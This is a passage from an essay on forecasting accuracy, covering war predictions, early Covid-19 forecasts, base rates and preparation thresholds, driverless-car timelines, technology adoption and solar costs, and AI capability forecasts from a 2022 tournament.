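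Budanov had predicted the invasion only a few weeks too early. In May 2022 he told Sky News that the war would reach a turning point in the second half of August, that most of the fighting would be over by the end of the year, and that a coup against Putin was already under way. Ukraine won back a lot of territory that autumn, but the fighting went on, and Russia still held Crimea at the end of the year. Putin survived a mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group in June 2023 and won another term in March 2024. Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, said in early 2023 that Ukraine could retake Crimea by the end of that August, but Russia still held it then.

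Correctly predicting the outbreak of a war is only weak evidence that someone can foresee what follows. Budanov had excellent information about troop movements, but whether there would be a coup in Moscow was a different question. The base rate for a leader's irregular exit was about 1.5% a year, and even if a failing war multiplied that by ten, Putin would most likely have stayed in power.

Iran's system of government survived a change of leader. Li and colleagues date Mojtaba Khamenei's succession to his father as supreme leader to 3 March, days after the first strikes. In late August traders still priced Polymarket's contract on nothing happening at 82%, which they would not have done if the regime had fallen. Li and colleagues found that the AI models were too optimistic at first, predicting rapid containment, and shifted towards predicting a longer conflict as news came in.

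### Whether a warning can prevent a war

Someone who wrongly predicts a war can sometimes plausibly say that the warning stopped it. In October 1994, for example, Iraq moved elite divisions towards Kuwait, the United States rushed troops to the region, and Iraq pulled back. PRIO's Håvard Hegre, who leads ViEWS, says more generally in a statement from the institute that diplomacy and outside intervention can change a conflict's course.

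A forecaster with many false alarms could still be very good if the warnings often prevented the events they predicted. But anyone can claim this after a failed prediction, so the claim needs its own evidence. At a minimum, someone with the power to change the outcome must have acted on the warning, and the threatening side must have begun preparations and then reversed them. The Iraqi case meets both conditions, though Saddam Hussein may have been bluffing. Iraqi documents or testimony could settle whether he was.

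When a predicted war does not happen, it can be hard to tell whether the warnings prevented it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials released unusual amounts of intelligence, partly in the hope of deterring Putin, and news reports named 16 February as a likely date. Russia did not invade that day. If Putin had then called off the attack, supporters of the disclosures would have credited them, and sceptics would have said that he had never meant to invade. He attacked eight days later, so the warnings at most delayed him.

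A forecasting system with many cases allows a better test of whether mediation prevents violence. Suppose ViEWS gave 100 places a 20% chance of an outbreak and mediators went to 50 of them. If violence broke out in 10 of the places they left alone and in 4 of those they visited, the mediators may have prevented six outbreaks. But a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, and mediators might choose places where peace was likely anyway. Choosing the 50 places at random would remove that bias, but few governments would agree to it.

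Prevention can't explain most false alarms. Hegre and colleagues describe limiting the damage from a conflict as a more realistic use of forecasts than stopping it. Mittermaier and colleagues' model often predicted a raised chance of violence in map squares near active fighting where none then occurred, and few of those squares can have stayed peaceful because someone acted on the forecast.

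## The start of the Covid-19 pandemic

In January and February 2020 most officials, journalists and forecasters expected the new coronavirus from Wuhan to remain largely a problem for China. Earlier outbreaks gave them good reason to expect this. By late March governments across the world had closed schools and borders.

The World Health Organization (WHO) picked up the first reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. According to WHO's timeline (2020), on 14 January, when China had 41 confirmed cases, the organization tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", but said at a briefing that limited transmission was "certainly possible". That day, Chinese health officials warned of a major public health event in a closed conference call, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. Forecasters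 abroad could not have known about the call, but by 21 January WHO's regional office said publicly that people were infecting one another.

WHO's emergency committee split evenly on 23 January over whether to declare an international emergency. Several members thought they had too little information to make a yes-or-no decision, and the rules allowed no intermediate warning. WHO declared the emergency a week later, when it knew of 98 cases outside China. On 4 February its director-general urged governments to use a "window of opportunity", because "in the rest of the world we only have 176 cases".

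Journalists mostly used the low numbers to reassure people. Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* (2026) collects some of their headlines and posts. On 31 January Vox tweeted, "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." BuzzFeed told readers to worry about the flu instead, and on 1 February the Washington Post called flu "a much bigger threat than coronavirus, for now". This was correct as a comparison of deaths in January. But WHO's *Novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020) shows confirmed cases rising about 28-fold in the nine days to 30 January, from 282 to 7,818. Flu deaths don't grow that fast, though some of the increase in coronavirus cases came from laboratories catching up with older infections.

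Specialists were already giving more pessimistic estimates. In January researchers at Imperial College London estimated that each infected person passed the virus to about 2.6 others, so control measures would have to block more than 60% of transmission (1 − 1/2.6) to stop the epidemic growing. On 28 January Hong Kong Free Press (2020) reported that researchers expected at least tens of thousands of cases over several months. On 10 February Fortune (2020) described a model that implied about 500,000 infections in Wuhan, where officials had counted 16,902. Days later Ira Longini, a WHO adviser, warned that two-thirds of the world's population could catch the virus, according to Panorama.am's *Coronavirus could infect two-thirds of globe, research shows* (2020).

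### What the forecasters predicted

The first Metaculus question on the virus, *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020), opened on 19 January with a scale that stopped at 100,000 infections for the year. When it closed on 10 February, forecasters put a 79% probability on the total exceeding 100,000. Metaculus had by then opened a replacement question (2020) with a scale that ran to a billion, but the answer was above that too.

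Forecasts of deaths were much less accurate. Jgalt (2020), in *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, asked Metaculus users for the worldwide toll before 2021. In early February their median was only slightly above 10,000. The median had risen to 2.04 million when the question closed in November, and the question eventually resolved at 5.08 million. Yet in the question's first days the same crowd had put the chance of more than 100 million deaths at 2% or 3%. The median alone doesn't show that many of these forecasters took a catastrophe seriously.

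The best-known miss was on a question about the number of cases WHO would have reported by 20 March, which Good Judgment Open posed in *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus* (2020). The highest of the five possible answers was "more than 200,000". On 20 February Tetlock's superforecasters gave that answer a 3% chance, according to *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Two weeks later they had seen no reason to change their forecast, according to the Winton Centre's *New blog*. WHO's count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

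A single miss at 3% proves little, but other forecasts were also too low. On 21 February, Good Judgment Open (2020) asked how many people would die by 1 June, with "more than 5,500" as the highest option. Deaths passed that number by 15 March. In mid-March, 18 infectious disease experts predicted an average of about 20,000 confirmed American cases by a date less than two weeks away. There were 122,653, partly because New York had rapidly expanded its testing. These errors all concern the same epidemic, so they aren't independent evidence.

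### A low count that was doubling

Suppose a country had five cases four days ago and has ten today. A no-change forecast would be ten cases. A trend forecast could extend either a rise of 1.25 cases a day or a doubling every four days, since both fit these counts.

| Days from now | No change | Same number of new cases a day | Same doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 12 | 10 | 25 | 80 |
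| 28 | 10 | 45 | 1,280 |
| 40 | 10 | 60 | 10,240 |
| 56 | 10 | 80 | 163,840 |

The last column follows from 10 × 2^(t/4), where t is the number of days. After four days all three forecasts still look reasonable, and even a week of data would not clearly rule any of them out. After eight weeks the first two are wrong by a factor of thousands. Because infected people infect others, it is natural to extrapolate the doubling time until immunity or changes in behaviour slow the spread. Anyone who said there was no need to panic because the United States had only ten cases was treating a point on this curve as a stable level.

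In February 2020, the worldwide total of Covid-19 cases did not show that cases outside China were doubling, because nearly 99% of the total was in China, where lockdowns had almost stopped the growth. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 20 February gives 75,748 cases worldwide, of which only 548 were new. Another 29 days at that pace would have brought the total to about 92,000, so 200,000 seemed unlikely.

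| Date in 2020 | Cases outside China | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February | 176 | |
| 13 February | 447 | 6.7 days |
| 20 February | 1,073 | 5.5 days |
| 26 February | 2,918 | 4.2 days |
| 20 March | about 152,800 | 4.0 days |

If cases outside China had kept doubling every 5.5 days after 20 February, there would have been about 40,000 of them by 20 March and roughly 120,000 cases worldwide. For the world total to pass 200,000, cases outside China had to double every 4.3 days. The trend was also hard to read because more than half of the cases outside China on 20 February were on one quarantined cruise ship, the Diamond Princess. A probability well below 50% was therefore defensible. But 3% gave very little weight to the chance that the doubling time would shorten by about a day, when most countries were testing few people and missing infections.

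Keeping the forecast at 3% into March is harder to defend. On 26 February WHO reported more new cases outside China (459) than inside it (412). Repeating the calculation with that day's figures gives about 213,000 cases by 20 March. The actual total was 234,073. Yet in early March the superforecasters' confidence that the total would be between 100,000 and 200,000 peaked at 96%, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). They had been slow to react to news, which was also the more common fault among volunteers in the Good Judgment Project.

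On 13 March they still gave that range an 86% probability. Eurasia Group noted that the case count had risen by about 7,000 in a day to 125,288 and would reach around 190,000 "at this rate". But it said faster spread could easily carry the count past 200,000. Over the next eight days the count rose by an average of about 13,600 a day, and by 24,247 on the last day.

Extrapolating from a doubling time is also risky. Ten cases become about 6,500 in four weeks if they double every three days, but only about 490 if they double every five. If they doubled every four days, they would exceed the world's population in less than four months, so growth has to slow before then. A late-February forecast that reflected this uncertainty would have covered a very wide range, with a substantial probability on totals many times higher than the latest count.

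### When more than half the questions resolved Yes

Questions on Metaculus also resolved Yes more often than usual early in the pandemic. In July 2020 Anthony Aguirre, one of the site's founders, posted a rough count showing that since 1 March, 54% of its yes-or-no questions had resolved Yes, as had 62% of those in its pandemic section. The historical average was around 30%.

A forecaster who kept answering 30% to every question would have had an expected Brier score of about 0.31 over those months, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Including turbulent periods in the historical average would hardly have helped. If one year in ten has a Yes rate of 54% and the other nine have 30%, the long-run average is 32%, which describes neither kind of year well. A forecaster gains much more from noticing which kind of year has begun.

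Aguirre's count doesn't show that the world had become permanently more eventful. Some of the new questions were about the pandemic itself, so a single surprise could settle many of them at once. A count made in July also favours questions that resolved early, which are more often Yes. The 30% was an average over mostly calm years, when questions about elections, technology and science were largely unrelated, so it didn't indicate how many questions could resolve the same way at once.

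### The rule that is nearly always right

In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander later illustrated the wider problem with invented characters. A security guard hears noises every night, and it is always the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it. A futurist who dismisses every new invention could be replaced with a rock bearing the message that nothing ever changes. These characters are almost always right, but their answers provide no information because they are the same whether or not the danger is real.

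Alexander worries more that such experts create false confidence. Suppose a disaster has a base rate of 0.1%. Several experts say they have studied the case and the disaster won't happen, so a listener lowers the probability to 0.001%. If the experts were only repeating the base rate, the listener has learned nothing and now understates the risk a hundredfold.

In his longest example, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest volcanologists sometimes raise the alarm, and the queen punishes them when nothing happens. Those who always say it won't erupt get promoted. After 500 years they are the only ones left to advise her, although the chance of at least one eruption in that time is about 39%.

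Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replied that the futurist's rock, which gives every change almost no chance, would lose once somebody scored its forecasts, because the first change that happened would ruin its record. This is true of the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast of something that happens, but not of the Brier score, which gives 0% and a small, accurate probability almost the same score.

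Mowshowitz is more convincing when he doubts the 99.9% figure. To be right that often, a columnist who debunked two strange claims a week could make only one mistake in ten years. He suspects that a columnist who took on open questions, such as Covid treatments, might not be right even 90% of the time. The records of forecasting platforms support him, because even in the samples with the fewest Yes results, more than one in ten questions resolved Yes. He also blames the queen more than her advisers, because they will reassure her if she rewards reassurance. He suggests that she work out how often her advisers should raise an alarm, become suspicious when too many years pass without one, and reward warnings that were justified by the evidence even if no eruption followed.

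Zucker accepts "nothing ever happens" as a reasonable default for most questions, but argues that it fails when an event has no close precedent, because people then wait for proof. He illustrates the incentives in 2020 with the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic, though it still might. She had privately told her family to plan for quarantine. She later said she had held back in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials.

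His remedy is wider use of prediction markets, which pay people for being right about unpopular risks. The events of early 2020 cast some doubt on it. The superforecasters had strong incentives to be accurate but gave the wrong answer, and Alexander points out that the stock market, where far more money was at stake, reached a record high on 12 February.

### Epidemics that stayed small

Covid alone is a poor guide to how often forecasters should believe warnings of a pandemic, because several earlier outbreaks caused alarm but did not become severe pandemics. In 1976, after a new swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the US health secretary passed on a projection of a million American deaths. The virus never spread widely. SARS, a close relative of the Covid virus, killed 774 people in 2002–03 and then disappeared. In 2005 a senior United Nations official said that a bird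 flu pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The H5N1 strain that prompted the warning caused fewer than 500 confirmed deaths over the next 15 years. Swine flu did cause a pandemic in 2009, but it was much milder than many had feared.

The 2014 Ebola epidemic is the closest parallel, because that forecast also came from extrapolating growth. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that cases could pass a million within months if nobody did more to stop the disease. The epidemic ended up causing about 30,000 cases, nearly all in three West African countries. The projection's main condition did not hold, because by then a large international effort to isolate patients and bury the dead safely was under way.

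These five alarms were all on record in January 2020, and none had led to a global catastrophe. With 0 catastrophes in 5 alarms, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 7, or 14%, for the next one. Another five alarms that came to nothing would lower it to 8%. The list is short and hand-picked, but it suggests a starting figure of around 10% for an outbreak that had already caused worldwide alarm. People could also pass on the new virus before they felt ill, which had rarely happened with SARS, and this made isolating the sick much less effective. On 4 February, WHO called such spread possible but did not yet know how often it happened.

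### Acting on a 10% chance

A 10% chance of a pandemic means there probably won't be one, and many people didn't think beyond that. Alexander compares this with a survey he ran on cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Regular users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for cryonics, gave it a 12% chance of working. A control group with no interest in it gave 15%. The two groups roughly agreed on the odds but disagreed about whether a chance of that size was worth paying for.

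Let p be the chance of the disaster, C the cost of preparing and L the loss that preparation would avoid. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

Suppose a hospital can spend $2 million on masks and gowns that would save it $50 million in a pandemic. The purchase is worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic is above 2/50, or 4%. At a 10% chance, the expected saving is $5 million, so the hospital should buy the equipment even though it will probably never need it. Over ten such alarms, it would on average spend $20 million and save $50 million, with nine of the purchases wasted. At a 2% chance, the expected saving is only $1 million, so the hospital should not buy the equipment. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about hurricane warnings at a port, where a 2% risk may not justify cancelling voyages but ignoring a 20% risk could be disastrous.

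The threshold depends on the measure. If closing a city's schools costs $200 million and would avoid $1 billion of losses, closing them is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 20%, so the same 10% forecast justifies the masks but not the closures. Alexander argues that a chance of 10% or 20% would have justified quarantines and social distancing. He may well be right, but he doesn't estimate the costs. L also counts only the loss that the measure would prevent, which can be a small part of the total damage. Zucker extends the argument to AI and says that even a modest chance of a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution should dominate planning. That follows only if some preparation would change the outcome enough to justify it.

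Waiting for better evidence can be sensible, but when cases double every four days, a government that waits eight days will face four times as many. Acting early can also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against swine flu. The expected epidemic never came, and several hundred of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour making the vaccine and storing it until the virus began to spread. That would have cost nearly as much but avoided most of the injuries.

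## Driverless cars and other technologies forecast too early

Forecasts about driverless cars overestimated how much would change over several years, unlike those about Covid-19, which mostly underestimated change over the following weeks. Google began testing driverless cars in 2009, and from about 2015 several companies told the public when to expect them.

| Who and when | Forecast | What existed on that date |
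|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Taxis in the Phoenix suburbs, mostly with an employee at the wheel |
| BMW, 2016 | Fully automated cars in production by 2021 | None |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of taxis with no steering wheel by 2021 | None |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | A few test cars with safety drivers |
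| General Motors, 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | None open to the public |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2022 | Several hundred cars |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None |

Google's project became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its safety recalls in November covered 4,488 vehicles. Bloomberg estimated that more than 1,200 of its cars were in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*), so these three areas had roughly two-thirds of the fleet. Waymo's cars drive about 6 million miles a week without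 a driver. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 10,000.

Tesla started much later. Musk planned to have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025, but only about 20 were running without a supervisor in June 2026, according to Liu (2026) in China's *National Business Daily*. Growth then picked up, and by late November Tesla had registered 1,107 of its two-seat Cybercabs in Texas, 518 of which riders had logged (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's, though Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo's still drove seven times as many nationally.

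### Late or wrong

A forecast is late if the event happens after the stated date, and wrong if it never happens. Urmson's forecast was late. Teenagers in Nashville can now hail a driverless car through an account linked to a parent's, according to Waymo (2026). Ford's forecast is harder to classify because it was wrong about Ford, which never ran a driverless taxi service, but other companies later did. The distinction mattered little to Ford, which wrote off $2.7 billion in 2022 on Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer wrongly predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025, and there is no sign that this is about to happen.

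The trouble with calling a forecast late is that anyone can do it for as long as the event remains possible. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, an essay from 2025, describes Musk as having predicted about seven years in a row that Teslas would reach full autonomy, or something close to it, within about a year. If he gave each prediction an 80% chance, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss all seven with probability

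0.2⁷ ≈ 1 in 78,000

Even if Musk gave each forecast only a 50% chance of coming true, the probability of seven straight misses was 1 in 128 by his own odds. The misses don't have to be independent for this calculation to hold, because he made each forecast knowing that the earlier ones had failed. After three or four misses, his own earlier dates were the best reference class for his next one. But anyone who concluded that Tesla would never run a car with nobody in it would also have been wrong.

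### Why driverless cars took so long

By 2015 Google's cars could handle most ordinary driving, but not enough rare situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation a car can't handle, and each arises once in 10 million miles. The car will encounter one of them every 10,000 miles on average, which is too often if nobody is at the wheel. Yet a test fleet that drives a million miles a year will take ten years to encounter 63% of them. Waymo now covers 10 million miles in under two weeks, so it can find such problems much faster.

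Problems with driverless cars can recur months after they are found. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. The state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo had already stopped freeway rides for more than two months that year after similar incidents in May.

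Even a safe car takes a long time to prove safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more dangerous than that. The distance n satisfies

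(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years.

Waymo reached 270 million miles in June 2026. The calculation assumes a spotless record, but at least one Waymo car was in a fatal pile-up, which a human driver caused. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and have prevented 841, which implies about 185 crashes where humans would have had about 1,026. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the comparison depends on how well Waymo matched the human drivers' roads to those its cars use. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

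Regulators then have to accept the proof, and in the United States they do so state by state. California requires permission from one agency to drive without a human and from another to charge for rides. Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* reports that the second agency let Waymo expand into a total of 18 counties in August 2026. A lack of rules can delay a company as much as strict rules can. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that progress is much slower in places with no rules on robotaxis.

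Liability also made companies cautious. When people drive, they and their insurers usually pay for the crashes they cause. A company that removes the driver takes on that cost for every car it runs, and one software fault can cause the same crash many times. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and the Cruise car dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. A company can still be liable when there is a driver in the seat. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, although the driver had admitted to being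 distracted.

Each ride must also cover part of the cost of the vehicle. About 4,000 cars provide half a million rides a week, or roughly 18 rides per car per day. If a car with its sensors costs $150,000 and lasts five years, the vehicle alone costs about $4.60 a ride, before charging, cleaning, insurance and repairs. Empty miles add to the cost. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, so each mile with a passenger required nearly two miles of driving. Remote staff helped the cars about four times per 100 rides. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

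A company can copy its software to a new car in minutes but still has to open each city separately. It first maps the streets and tests with specialist drivers, as AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes. It may then admit riders gradually. Waymo ran a limited service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa for part of 2026 before opening it to everyone in October, according to its *From the road* (2026). In February Waymo was in six metropolitan areas and said it was "laying the groundwork" for rides in more than 20 additional cities in 2026. By the end of October it was in 15. Whether that counts as a miss depends on what "groundwork" means, and such wording makes corporate forecasts hard to score.

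### How often technology forecasts come true

Several researchers have scored large sets of old forecasts, and their results differ widely. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) used a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. Carie Mullins (2012) scored 975 forecasts from many sources for a US government project. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020.

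| Study | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Reviewers judged that the innovation had arrived by 2000 | Under 50% overall, about 80% in computing and communications |
| Mullins | The event came within 30% of the predicted waiting time | Nearly 40% for forecasts up to ten years ahead, about 14% beyond that |
| Kott and Perconti | Experts judged how accurate each forecast was | "Quite high" accuracy, especially for information technology |

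Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for scoring forecasts. Under Mullins's rule, a 2010 forecast that a technology will arrive in 2020 is correct if it arrives between 2017 and 2023. Under a rule like Albright's, the technology only has to arrive by 2020. If it arrives in 2015, the forecast fails Mullins's test but passes the other, and if it arrives in 2022, the results are reversed.

The rules also determine which errors a researcher can find. A forecast that something will happen by 2000 can fail only by being too optimistic, so all of Albright's misses were too optimistic. Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, counted errors in both directions and found that forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. This is evidence against the view that technology generally arrives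 later than forecast.

The samples differ too. Kahn and Wiener's list covered medicine, transport and space, while Kott and Perconti's forecasters wrote about military equipment, some of which researchers were already developing. But in both studies, forecasts about computing were more accurate than most others. Albright attributed this to decades of steady improvement in computers' power and cost. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about handling information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, and driverless cars depend on both.

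Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Driverless cars fit this pattern, since the engineers were right that a computer could drive a taxi but badly wrong about the date.

### Electric motors in factories

A technology can also work and be on sale for decades before most of its potential users adopt it. The economic historian Paul David described the standard example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, nearly 40 years after Edison's stations opened, and reached about 80% by the end of the 1920s.

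Factory owners had sensible reasons to adopt electricity slowly. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its power down to the machines. At first many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put machines in the order the work required, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. But that required a new factory, and few owners would tear down an old one that still made money. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design the new plants, and electricity had to get cheaper.

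David calculated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. An investor who predicted this in 1890 would have been right about the technology but would have waited more than 30 years for the result. David used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and economists now compare it with firms' slow adoption of AI.

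The later growth was fairly predictable to anyone who chose the right kind of trend. The electric share of power rose from 5% in 1899 to around 50% in about 1919. Growth at the same percentage rate would give an impossible 158% for 1929. An S-shaped curve, which slows as the share nears 100%, gives a better estimate. The odds of a unit of power being electric rose from 1:19 to 1:1, a 19-fold increase in 20 years. Another ten years at that pace multiplies the odds by √19, or about 4.4, which gives a share of 81%. In 1899, though, nobody could have fitted this curve with any confidence, because so little of the growth had happened.

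### Solar power

Official forecasters made the opposite error about solar panels. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected in its 2010 *World Energy Outlook* that the world would have 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2024, according to a 2015 review by the Energy Watch Group. The world passed that level in January 2015 and had about 2,000 GW by the end of 2024.

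The world had about 1 GW of solar capacity in 2000 and 40 GW at the end of 2010, including about 17 GW added that year. Those figures are enough to compare the IEA's projection with two simple rules.

| Method | Capacity at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| IEA projection | 180 GW |
| Same number of gigawatts added every year as in 2010 | about 280 GW |
| Same percentage growth as in 2000–2010 | about 7,000 GW |
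| Actual | about 2,000 GW |

The IEA's figure implied that the world would add only about 10 GW a year, well below what it had just added, so it was lower than even a forecast of constant yearly installations. The percentage trend was too high by a factor of 3.5 and the IEA's figure was too low by a factor of 11, but the trend's error was larger in gigawatts. Actual growth averaged about 32% a year, down from 45% in the decade before, so the best forecast would have assumed exponential growth at a falling rate.

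In the IEA's defence, its outlooks describe what would follow from particular government policies, and governments later did more for solar than the 2010 edition assumed. But later editions were also too low, and the agency could have used its past errors to correct them, as Musk could have done with his forecasts.

Forecasters also underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020. On average, they had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none had them falling by more than 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have cut costs by 23%, while the actual rate cut them by 80%. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and manufacturers learned from the extra production how to cut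 costs further.

### When a trend forecast does better

Solar power suited a trend forecast because the quantity people wanted to predict had a long, steady record. Factories turn out identical panels by the million, and a homeowner in Germany can buy some without waiting for a buyer in China, so no single refusal could stop the growth. A sceptic who pointed to solar's tiny share of electricity in 2010 was ignoring its growth rate, much as people did with the early Covid counts.

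Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested rules for predicting costs on 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, was the most accurate. A rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. Both rules probably look more accurate in this sample than they are, because a technology that fails early seldom leaves a long record to test. Forecasters have overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, so the same steady progress shouldn't be expected from every clean technology.

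In 2016 nobody had a comparable record for driverless cars. The closest measure was the distance Google's test cars drove in California between times a human had to take over. It rose from about 1,200 miles in the 2015 report to 5,100 in the next. If it had kept growing fourfold each year, it would have passed 300,000 miles by 2019, but Waymo reported about 13,000. Two points were too few to establish a trend, and companies had some freedom to decide which takeovers to report. Even from a smooth record, nobody could have predicted when California would permit a paid service or whether Ford would keep funding one.

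Waymo's ride count now provides a better series, but extrapolating from a few months of it can mislead. In August 2024 Reuters' *Alphabet’s Waymo robotaxi unit doubles its paid rides in three months* put the figure at 100,000 a week. If rides had kept doubling every three months, Waymo would now give more than 20 million a week. By late March 2026 it was giving 500,000, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting service. Rides had grown fivefold in 19 months, doubling about every eight months. At that rate, they would reach a million a week by early December. Waymo's own target was a million a week by the end of the year.

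FutureSearch estimates that the actual number in late November was between 550,000 and 700,000, so a forecast of no change since March was closer than one that extended the trend. The summer's freeway suspension seems to have been one cause of the slowdown, since rides in California fell in July and August and recovered in September after freeway trips resumed. Waymo's fleet is still growing. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a plan for 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, the number Waymo had once hoped to have by about 2022. To reach that from 4,000 in October 2026, Waymo would have to double its fleet about every six months, but the fleet grew by only about 16% between June and November.

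## Forecasts of AI capabilities since 2022

Forecasters expected driverless taxis far too soon, but since 2022 most of them have underestimated how quickly AI models would improve at mathematics and programming. In one tournament, the same group of people expected too much progress in clean energy and too little in AI.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and specialists with other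 specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined groups debated again before submitting new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Some were about benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers use to test AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

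| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The probability of a numerical score depends partly on how narrowly the organisers defined it, so the olympiad figures are the easiest to interpret. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Superforecasters had put the chance of a gold medal at roughly 2–3%.

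The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the domain experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 600,000. The actual amount was about 10,000 tonnes.

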